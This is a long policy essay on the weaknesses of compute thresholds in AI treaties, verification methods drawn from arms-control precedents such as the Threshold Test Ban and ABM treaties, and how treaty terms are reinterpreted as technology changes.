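In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, gave an early account of the main objection to compute thresholds. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds like those in the AI Act would probably fail to reduce risk. One of the essay's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models had outperformed by the following year. By the rule of thumb for training compute, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller models, took about 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

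Cohere also had a commercial interest in the subject, but later developments have mostly supported Hooker's argument. OpenAI released o1-preview two months after the essay appeared, and reasoning models like it can improve their answers by computing for longer, with no extra training. Epoch could not estimate o1's training compute from its test scores, because good scores no longer implied a large training run.

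Distillation weakens the proxy in another way. A small "student" model trained on the outputs of a large "teacher" model can come close to the teacher's performance on many tasks. Suppose training the teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and training the student took only 2 × 10^24. The student is well below the EU threshold if the developer counts only the student's training, but above it, at 3.2 × 10^25, if the developer also counts the teacher's.

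In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would include the teacher model when counting the cost and compute of a distilled model. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted training cost of about $6 million excluded the model that helped to teach it. They note that the Commission's draft guidelines also supported counting teachers. The final guidelines, as Meyers and colleagues describe them, treat a distilled model as part of the original model if the same provider made both. This does not apply when another company does the distilling, although the risk is not obviously smaller in that case.

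Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that a developer obtained free and that anyone can use, partly because nobody can reliably trace how those resources were made. A company could then distil a powerful open model and count only the compute used to train the student. They do suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model and leaving the earlier training out of the count. The general exemption would be hard to defend in a treaty against dangerous models, since the danger does not depend on whether the teacher was free.

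Changes to an existing model raise a similar difficulty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, more than the Act's threshold for systemic risk, without meeting the criterion. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of that amount. The Commission calls its criterion forward-looking and expects it may have to change.

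Training compute is still a fairly good way to identify frontier models, where regulators most need to look for new abilities. Companies still build their most capable models with very large training runs, and models trained with more compute still tend to score better on tests. However, being below the compute threshold is now weaker evidence that a model is safe than it used to be.

### Adding a test that does not depend on compute

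Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as an alternative to compute. It is technology-neutral and easier to measure, and they think it is harder to manipulate. It also reflects how many people a faulty model could affect. But it would be a poor trigger for a treaty on mass harm, because one user with a pathogen could cause such harm, and a model that only the developer's own staff can use would have almost no users.

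California and New York combine compute thresholds with revenue thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. Any developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents, among other duties. The heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue figures.

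The revenue test solves part of the ageing problem. If 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2030, as in Epoch's median projection, many will come from companies with modest sales, to which the strictest rules will not apply. The states can therefore leave the compute threshold unchanged for longer without burdening every start-up. But a developer must exceed both figures, so the revenue test can only narrow the law. It cannot bring a dangerous model trained with 10^24 FLOP under the strictest rules, even if one of the world's richest companies made it.

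Casper and colleagues recommend the opposite combination, in which crossing either a cost threshold or a compute threshold triggers duties. Paying experts to write training data is expensive but takes no compute, while having a model generate it is cheap but takes a lot, so it would be harder for a developer to stay below both thresholds than below one. They also want regulators to revisit the figures every three or six months. California requires its technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

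Revenue would be a poor measure for a treaty. A military laboratory has no sales, and a government could finance a company that sells nothing. Some private developers also have no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Spending would be a better measure because every large project needs money, whatever its source, although governments can hide budgets more easily than listed companies can. A spending threshold would also become outdated, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls along with the compute it requires.

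## Whether compliance can be verified

A compute or spending limit restrains a rival state only if others can check compliance. Supporters of specific wording often treat this as decisive, because inspectors can count operations but not "unacceptable risk". The history of arms control does not fit that view well. Two governments argued for years over a limit written as a plain number, while the ban on biological weapons is one of the longest-lasting weapons bans even though it names no technique and has no inspectors.

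Inspectors need something to observe, access to it, an agreed way of turning what they observe into a result, and a standard for deciding what to do when the result is doubtful. The compute ban and the risk ban lack different items on this list.

| What inspectors need | Compute ban | Risk ban |
|---|---|---|
| Something to observe | Chips, power use, records of training | The model's behaviour in tests |
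| A way of counting | Rules on which operations belong to a run | Agreed tests and a pass mark |
| Access | Data centres and their logs | The model itself |
| A standard for doubt | A margin of error in FLOP | How much evidence of danger is enough |

The annex version needs both columns because the accusing state still has to prove the danger below the compute threshold. The words "more than 10^25 FLOP" are not enough to fill in any of these cells.

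### Sixteen years of argument over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a clear limit of 150 kilotons, but neither side could measure the other's explosions directly. American scientists had no access to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and had to estimate yields from tremors recorded by seismometers abroad. The two governments had agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions, but only once the treaty was ratified, and the US Senate did not approve it until 1990.

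The magnitude of a tremor rises by roughly three quarters of a unit when the yield of the explosion is ten times greater. An analyst can therefore estimate the yield from

log10(yield) = (magnitude − *a*) ÷ 0.75,

where *a* depends on the rock that the signal passes through. The Americans knew *a* for their own site in Nevada. But the rock deep under Nevada is hotter and weakens the signal more, so the same bomb produces a larger tremor in Kazakhstan. If the difference is 0.3 of a unit and the analyst ignores it, the estimate is too high by a factor of

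10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75) = 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5,

and a lawful test of 100 kilotons looks like one of 250. The US government did allow for the difference, but a number of seismologists thought it allowed too little.

Officials in the Reagan administration put the remaining uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons might register as anything from 75 to 300. The parties had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. That was a sensible standard for doubtful cases, but it helped little when the parties could not agree whether a breach had happened.

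In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. American and Soviet teams also measured one explosion at each other's sites that year. The American method timed how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed this kind of measurement for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspection above 35. The treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

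For sixteen years the parties had a precise limit but no agreed way to measure compliance with it, and one still accused the other of cheating.

### What belongs in a compute count

A FLOP total has a similar problem, although the operations take place inside machines that keep records. Somebody has to decide which operations belong to a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's final training run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Earlier versions that it abandoned took another 1.5 × 10^24, and generating the training data with a different model took 2 × 10^24. The final run alone is below the compute ban's limit, but the whole project comes to

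8 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above it.

Casper and colleagues would count all of a project's computation, including repeated calculations, work on abandoned versions, and multiplications by zero, which chips perform even though they contribute nothing to the result. In mid-2025 they knew of only two published sets of guidance on such counts, an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission's draft guidelines. The two disagreed on points such as whether to count the teacher models used in distillation.

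The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts large searches for good training settings as training if they update a model's parameters. Generating data does not update parameters, so it appears to fall outside the definition, and the project in the example would then count as 2 × 10^24 FLOP smaller. The draft's FLOP limit is the same either way.

Some of the counting rules require a judgement about purpose. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute threshold does not discourage it. They acknowledge that developers may describe ordinary improvements as safety work, so they propose an itemised report that gives a reason for every exemption and estimate, which an auditor can check. An inspector reading the report has to decide whether a piece of training made the model more capable, which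 is close to the kind of question the threshold was meant to avoid.

These problems are manageable, since accountants deal with comparable ones when they value a company. But accountants already have shared standards, and the parties to a compute ban would have to write a shared set before the first inspection, preferably in the technical annex. Otherwise, each government would apply the method that suited its own developers.

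### Access to data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale training. It divides the work into checking what a state declares and checking that the state has declared everything. Inspectors would check declarations by confirming that a model came from the computation its developer reported, and that the model, its data and its code have the properties the rules require. They would check for undeclared training by accounting for the use of every known data centre and looking for unknown ones.

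The paper describes six sources of evidence that are largely independent of one another:

- security features inside AI chips, which could keep trustworthy logs
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any of these could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. They acknowledge that much of the hardware does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but they depend on the willingness of people inside a project to talk. Careless inspection could also leak the models and code it was meant to protect.

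Ansari is more pessimistic about the timetable. He rates twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. He cites one estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. If negotiators began today, they could rely on such meters in roughly five and a half to eight years. If compute needs keep falling as they have been, any figure negotiators chose now would be badly out of date by then.

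Existing law gives little reassurance that compliance can be verified, because the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own reports, according to Ansari. None of them had set up an independent technical means of checking a compute figure. Britain is only loosely comparable, since its scheme is voluntary and has no compute threshold, and the US order is no longer in force. The European Commission's new power to evaluate models should make false reports riskier. A treaty could not rely on self-reporting as much, because a government may share its developer's interest in a low figure.

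Indirect measurements can fill part of the gap. In cooperative cloud services, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false when few jobs are AI training. Suppose that a country runs 1,000 large computing jobs, that 20 of them are AI training, and that the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 19 of the 20 training runs and also 49 of the other 980 jobs, so about seven in ten of its alarms are false. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a conventional climate simulation, or show that a weather model is harmless. Such signals are useful for deciding where to look next, but a treaty that treated each alarm as a violation would soon collapse.

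Access also gets harder as the limit gets lower. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into keeping monitored data centres within the rules, ensuring new chips go into monitored data centres, and finding the computing capacity that already exists elsewhere. They expect the first two to remain workable at lower limits. Inspectors can monitor each chip on site or, as a last resort, switch off the whole site, and the supply chain for new AI chips has very few firms at its critical points. Finding existing capacity fails first, because a smaller facility looks more like any other building and leaves fewer records.

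Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that much is still unknown. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but had located the facilities for only 15% of the total. It was using public sources to look for large sites, so governments that had intelligence agencies and required owners to declare their chips would locate more. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only whether the checks are technically possible, not whether governments would allow them.

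A thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 operations a second need about 29 days to reach the hypothetical pathogen model's 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for thousands of chips working for months. A compute limit is therefore easiest to verify when it is set too high to cover this model. If the parties lower the limit to cover such dangerous models, they lose some of the ease of verification that was the reason for setting a numerical limit.

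### A lasting ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars its parties from developing, producing or keeping germs or toxins "of types and quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban does not list any organism or technique, and the parties have not had to amend it to cover genetic engineering.

The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992. Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, but the United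 States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a very similar ban based on purpose and has inspectors, so neutral wording alone does not explain a lack of inspectors.

Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical weapons. The amount of bacteria in a laboratory's freezer is a poorer guide to intentions than a stock of nerve agent, because the laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from a small sample. A trained AI model is similar, because anyone with one copy can make more at almost no cost. Training is the stage at which an AI project is physically large enough to measure, and this is a better argument for putting compute figures in a treaty than any general claim about precise wording. Those figures are much less useful for verifying a duty about who may possess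 or use a finished model.

### Testing for danger

States can check compliance with a neutral duty by testing what models do. For the risk ban, inspectors might give one group of novices access to a model and another group only the internet, ask both to plan a harmless procedure about as difficult as making a pathogen, and count how many in each group succeed. The parties would still have to agree on how large a difference between the groups is unacceptable, and small trials give doubtful results.

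Suppose that 3 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 1 of 20 without it. Even if the model gave no help and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the group with the model about 30% of the time. Governments could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the trial shows that the model is dangerous. A larger trial would narrow the disagreement, as better measurements did for underground nuclear tests. But a result that favors the developer is never conclusive, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the same model.

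Baker and colleagues point out that most of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule limits. Inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever tests the treaty calls for. If they can confirm that a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, they have already done much of the work needed to confirm that the resulting model scored below a given mark on a test of dangerous abilities. On this account, once the model exists, a capability limit is almost as easy to verify as a compute limit.

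Tests come late, since nobody can reliably predict dangerous abilities before training, as Scher and colleagues concede. The risk ban forbids states to *develop* an unacceptably dangerous system, so by the time a test finds one, the state has already breached the ban. Inspectors could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run if the results became worrying, but this assumes that dangerous abilities appear gradually enough to be noticed.

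A neutral duty at a later stage avoids the difficulty. One of the rules that Baker and colleagues consider would require tests of how much a frontier model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and would hold back its wide release until the developer had dealt with any unmanageable risk. A treaty article along those lines might read:

> No Party shall allow the release of an AI system until inspectors have tested whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

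This obligation names no technique, and anyone can check whether the test took place before the release. It would suit a government mainly worried about misuse by the public, but it would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who fear that a superintelligent system could cause harm before its release.

Audits and reports can show that a developer wrote a safety plan, ran the tests in it and told the regulator about incidents. They are much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a developer can follow a poor plan perfectly. A state that wants to verify a technology-neutral duty should therefore turn as much of it as possible into specific acts that leave a dated record. It should also accept that these acts are proxies for low risk, as training compute is a proxy for capability.

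### Human control without a method

The most prominent recent commitment on AI between the United States and China has no published way to verify it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions "other safeguards" but does not describe them. According to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

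Even the content is uncertain. According to AsiaOne, Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would leave out many smaller ones. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, let alone an agreement about them.

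More precise wording would clarify what "major" means but would not make compliance easier to check. The commitment already requires, in effect, at least one human to take part, yet an outside observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision, approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds or was not there. The evidence is in command procedures and software, which each country would be very reluctant to show the other.

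The understanding may still be worth having. Presumably neither leader wants a computer to start a war on his behalf, so each has his own reason to comply. Self-interest gives states less reason to comply with a limit on developing AI, because a state could expect to gain by cheating.

### A measurable share of a disputed category

"Pacing" proposals try to give inspectors a quantity to measure. On 18 November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing AI development meant or how it would work in practice. The same day, Larsen and Dean proposed a method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a research group. Under their plan, AI companies would cap the share of their compute used for capabilities research and development, and use the rest to serve customers or study safety. Larsen and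 Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a way for companies to disclose how they use their compute. A company would log every job on its chips, including the user, chip type and hours used. It would convert the hours into a common unit and separate capabilities work from everything else. It would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. In the example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Although the plan is for companies, Lifland argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs audited disclosures of this kind. For instance, delaying the use of a new model inside a company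 would achieve little if the audit missed some of the company's chips.

An auditor can count chips and hours, but deciding which of them to classify as capabilities work is much harder. Larsen and Dean include any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that it is hard to give a crisp definition. Under a 15% cap, a company with 100,000 chips might report using 13,000 of them, or 13%, for capabilities work. It might use another 5,000 to study how to make a model follow instructions more reliably, which makes the model both safer and more useful. If the auditor counts that project as capabilities work, the share rises to 18% and the company has broken the cap without changing how it uses its chips.

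Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, seek a definition on which reasonable experts would mostly agree. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss a harmful one. They note that the simplest definition, which treats everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would leave almost nothing to dispute. But it would also prevent the company from using the rest of its compute for safety research or its customers, which the cap is meant to allow. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification and propose their definition as a workable approximation.

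*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the proposal's own website, acknowledges that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. It argues that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reports 15% could be using as much as 21%, or two fifths more for capabilities research than the cap allows. A regulator might accept this error from a domestic company that it can fine, but two rival governments would have to decide whether they could accept it from each other. Nobody has yet tried the method on an unwilling company or state.

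A share of compute also doesn't measure the total amount used. If a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its compute but its total compute doubles every year, in a little over two years the research will use as much compute as it did before the cut.

### Where the number belongs

The test ban suggests that a treaty most needs a figure for deciding when verification is allowed. The 1990 protocol kept the 150-kiloton limit and added lower thresholds of 50 and 35 kilotons, which determined when one side could bring its instruments and inspectors to the other's test site. Because these thresholds were well below the limit, neither side had to prove a violation to gain access.

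In a treaty on dangerous AI, a numerical threshold matters more for the trigger for declarations and inspections than for the duty itself. A government that suspects a rival cannot show that a model is dangerous before its inspectors have seen it, and if the trigger were "serious risk", the rival could deny the risk and refuse entry. With a compute trigger, the developer knows in advance whether it has to report, and refusing inspectors can itself count as a breach. Baker and colleagues compare this approach with nuclear inspections. The testing article above also needs a compute trigger, because otherwise inspectors would have to test even harmless systems, such as spam filters, before release.

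The treaty's verification provisions also need numbers, including counting rules and a margin of error. Outside estimates of training compute are currently about as rough as the old estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields. If inspectors can measure a run only to within a factor of two, a result of 10^25 FLOP could mean anything from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. The treaty should state in advance whether a run with that result is permitted, forbidden or subject to closer inspection.

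The duty itself can remain technology-neutral if inspectors have access and an agreed test. A number in the duty may become outdated, and that risk is worth taking mainly where waiting for a test would be too late, as Scher and colleagues believe it would be with superintelligence. The scope hardly needs a number.

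## How treaty words are read when the technology changes

Inspectors can establish what a developer did, but someone still has to decide whether the treaty's words cover it, perhaps twenty years after the drafters chose them. International law has fairly settled rules for making that decision, and courts and tribunals have applied them to river boats, a railway and music downloads. The rules help less when two powerful governments disagree and no court can settle the dispute, as happened in the 1980s over missile defence.

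### The Vienna rules

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set out the rules for interpreting treaties. China and Russia are parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Suppose an AI treaty bans any "training run" above 10^25 FLOP but does not define "training run". Ten years later, a company lets a finished model work on hard problems for months and save notes on what it has learned. The model becomes much more capable, but its parameters never change. The table lists what a lawyer would consider in deciding whether this was a training run.

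| Material | In the example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Engineers use "training" for changing parameters, so probably no |
| Context, including the preamble and annexes | An annex counts "all computation that improves a model", so probably yes |
| Object and purpose | The treaty is meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, so probably yes |
| Later agreements and practice | Both governments have declared such projects for five years, so probably yes |
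| Special meaning | A glossary would probably have settled the question, but there is none |
| Drafting records | The negotiators rejected a proposal to include saved notes, so probably no |

Under Article 31, as reproduced in *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* (2017), the interpreter reads a treaty's terms in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. These elements form a single rule, so a lawyer weighs them together rather than relying on ordinary meaning alone. The context also includes agreements that all the parties made in connection with the treaty. Other rules of international law that bind the parties may also matter, though none does here.

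Later practice counts only if it shows that the parties agree on the meaning. If one government had declared such projects and the other had always refused, the practice would be little evidence of agreement. A special meaning replaces the ordinary one if the parties intended it, and whoever relies on the special meaning normally has to prove that intention.

Article 32 gives drafting records a smaller role. Le Bouthillier (2011), in *The Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties*, treats them as a supplement to the primary means in Article 31. An interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning, but may use them to determine it only if the other materials leave it ambiguous or obscure, or lead to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. The records call for caution partly because they are often incomplete and because states that join later had no part in the negotiations. In the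 example, the materials conflict enough for a lawyer to argue that the rejected proposal should count.

Neither article specifies whether "ordinary meaning" is the meaning when the parties signed or when the dispute arises, and for a treaty on fast-changing technology, that choice may decide the case.

### "Commerce" in 1858 and 2009

In an 1858 treaty, Costa Rica accepted that the San Juan River belonged to Nicaragua and received a perpetual right to navigate its lower part "con objetos de comercio". By the 1990s Costa Rican boats were taking tourists along the river. Nicaragua imposed charges and other conditions, and in 2005 Costa Rica sued.

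In *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice interpreted a phrase in an 1858 treaty. Nicaragua translated it as "with articles of trade", which would exclude passengers. The Court preferred "for the purposes of commerce", partly because Nicaragua's translation made the rest of the sentence meaningless. Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "commerce" meant trade in goods, not services such as tourism. The Court replied that the word's present meaning applied even if that meaning had changed since 1858.

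The Court based this on what the parties had intended. Normally they intend a word to keep the meaning it had at signature, but they can also intend its meaning to change. The Court presumed, as a general rule, that they had intended this if they used a generic term knowing that its meaning was likely to evolve, and made the treaty for a very long or indefinite period. "Commerce" in a perpetual treaty met both conditions. According to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's summary in *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (Opinio Juris, 2009), such a term has to be updated every time the treaty is applied.

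This method, evolutive interpretation, has limits. The Court did not extend the right of navigation to Costa Rican police boats, because policing is not commerce in either the original or the current sense of the word. Judge Skotnikov reached the same result as the Court on tourism, but more cautiously. He found later practice sufficient, because tourist boats had used the river for at least a decade without objection from Nicaragua. Relying on practice gives states more control over what they have agreed to, but it helps little with a technology too new for any practice to exist.

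A tribunal had gone further in 2005, in a dispute over a nineteenth-century rail route from Belgium across the Netherlands. Belgium wanted to modernise the line in ways the negotiators could not have foreseen. No generic term was in dispute, but the tribunal still preferred an evolving interpretation because it kept the treaty effective.

A court that followed these decisions would probably apply "AI system", in a treaty without an end date, to techniques invented after signing. It could not update "10^25 FLOP" the way a judge can update "commerce", because the ordinary meaning of a number does not change when algorithms improve.

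### Music without discs

When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised foreign companies some access to "sound recording distribution services". It later kept companies with foreign investment out of online music distribution, and the United States complained. According to the US trade representative's office, China argued that the words referred to physical products such as CDs and did not cover electronic distribution.

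In *China* (December 2009), the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body rejected the argument that a term's meaning is fixed when a country joins, citing the river judgment from five months earlier. It found "sound recording" and "distribution" generic enough that what they applied to could change over time. It added that fixed meanings could give two countries with identical commitments different obligations because they had joined in different years. An AI treaty would face the same problem if some governments joined a decade after the others.

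China also invoked an old principle that a doubtful obligation should restrict a state's sovereignty as little as possible. The Appellate Body replied that the ordinary rules had left no doubt for the principle to resolve. The ruling is a slightly weaker precedent than it looks, because China would probably have lost even on the 2001 meaning. The panel that first heard the case had found that companies were already distributing music online before China joined the WTO.

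Both rulings show drafters that generic words are likely to be read more broadly as technology changes. A government that wants its obligations to cover only present technology has to put that limit in the text. But governments know this, and they may refuse to sign a treaty with generic wording whose later meaning they cannot control.

A dispute over online gambling gives this worry some support. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" to foreign companies, and in 2005 the Appellate Body held that these included gambling. The US government said it had never meant to include gambling. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw the commitment and offered some trading partners access to other markets as compensation. It later blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, giving as one reason that the body had added to members' obligations.

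In these cases, governments resisted a ruling after they had joined, so the cases are only indirect evidence about whether governments would refuse to sign. The Framework Convention drew 21 signatories despite its broad definition, but its duties are weak. A government will probably worry more about an expanding definition if a breach means stopping a valuable AI project. Drafters could reduce this worry by letting the scope evolve while requiring the parties' consent to any stricter duty.

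### The dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The closest precedent for a treaty between AI rivals is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles because each side feared that a well-defended rival might be more willing to strike first.

Article II defined an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". This definition was functional, but the sentence continued with "currently consisting of" and a list of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Article III permitted limited deployments on land. Article V forbade each side to develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

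The negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty knew that lasers might one day replace interceptor missiles, so they added Agreed Statement D on systems "based on other physical principles". If such systems were created, limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement between the parties.

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its planners were interested in lasers and other weapons in space, but Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to rule out testing them there. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the legal case for this broad reading.

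| | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Currently consisting of" | Gives the 1972 examples of a functional category | Limits the category to those components |
| Article V | Bans development and testing of any space-based system | Bans it only for systems with the 1972 components |
| Agreed Statement D | Stops deployment of new kinds of fixed land-based system until the parties agree on limits | Is the main rule on all new kinds of system, and restricts only deployment |
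| Testing an anti-missile laser in orbit | Forbidden | Allowed |

Sofaer's best textual argument was that Statement D would have been largely unnecessary if Article II already covered future systems. Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the statement had a purpose, since fixed land-based systems were the only kind the parties were allowed to develop and test. They could also point out that "currently" would be an odd word to put before a closed list.

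Both sides used the secret negotiating record. Sofaer argued that the Soviet negotiators had refused to accept a ban on future technologies. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the broad reading, as did the Soviet government. Within days the Reagan administration said its reading was fully justified but that it would keep the research programme within the traditional limits for now.

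The Senate also objected on constitutional grounds. A president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, and that consent means little if a later president can change what they approved. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, examined the records and concluded in three speeches in March 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the traditional reading to the Senate in 1972. He also found that neither the two countries' later conduct nor the negotiating record justified a new reading.

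Congress then restricted spending on tests that only the broad reading would allow. When the Senate approved another missile treaty in 1988, it attached a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at approval. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later.

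The traditional reading seems better under the Vienna rules, because the definition begins with function, the treaty was of unlimited duration, and neither government had officially relied on the other reading for thirteen years. But no court ever ruled on the question, and neither side could outvote the other in the treaty's joint commission for such disputes. Congress largely decided the matter through its control of funding, and treaty drafters cannot assume that every party will have a legislature able and willing to do the same.

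The drafters could have avoided much of the dispute by writing "including, but not limited to" before the list of components. Statement D also needed a default, because it promised discussions without making clear which rules applied until they succeeded. An AI treaty that only promised talks about "systems developed by other methods" would repeat the mistake. A safer clause might read:

> This treaty applies in full to systems developed by methods not known at signature, unless the Parties agree otherwise.

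The open definition of training in the draft by Scher and colleagues goes some way towards this.

### A driver for every vehicle

Sometimes states decide that a new interpretation would not be enough. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. It defines a driver as a person and requires drivers to be in a fit physical and mental condition. A lawyer could argue that "driver" now includes software because it is a generic term in a treaty of indefinite duration, but that reading would override the definition.

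The parties amended the text twice instead. Since March 2016, driver-assistance systems have complied with the treaty if they meet UN technical rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Since July 2022, under a new article, a vehicle has counted as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and traffic law. The article applies only within the country whose law allows the system, so no party has to admit driverless cars.

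The second amendment took 18 months from its circulation in January 2021, because governments that stayed silent for a year counted as accepting it. That was slightly faster than adding Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules. But the amendment gave governments a freedom they did not have to use. They would watch the deadlines much more closely if silence counted as consent to a stricter limit on AI.

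The United States has managed without such an amendment. It belongs to an older road traffic convention, from 1949, which also requires a driver, yet companies there run taxis with nobody at the wheel. That convention has been read tolerantly instead of amended, probably because other governments had little reason to object to driverless taxis in the United States.

Some treaty words should keep their meaning when the technology changes. If a treaty requires "a human" to approve the use of nuclear weapons, this is meant to prevent software from taking the human's place. Drafters should say so explicitly, because the argument that "driver" includes software could otherwise be applied to "a human" too.

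Amendment and reinterpretation also depend on governments still wanting the treaty to work. In *Jurisprudential Space Junk* (2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof examines treaties that technological change has made obsolete but that formally remain in force, like dead satellites that stay in orbit. A 1907 declaration, for example, prohibited dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" until the end of the Third Peace Conference. The First World War prevented that conference, so the ban never formally expired for the states that accepted it, including Britain and the United States. Its wording could easily cover aeroplanes, but bombers became too useful for governments to give up.

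### "Artificial intelligence" under a new name

"Artificial intelligence" looks like a term whose meaning the International Court of Justice would allow to evolve. However, that meaning may narrow as well as broaden, because people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes routine, as they largely have with route planning. If a treaty left the term undefined, a government could argue in 2040 that an old but dangerous type of model was just ordinary software. The Framework Convention defines the term, so public usage matters less there.

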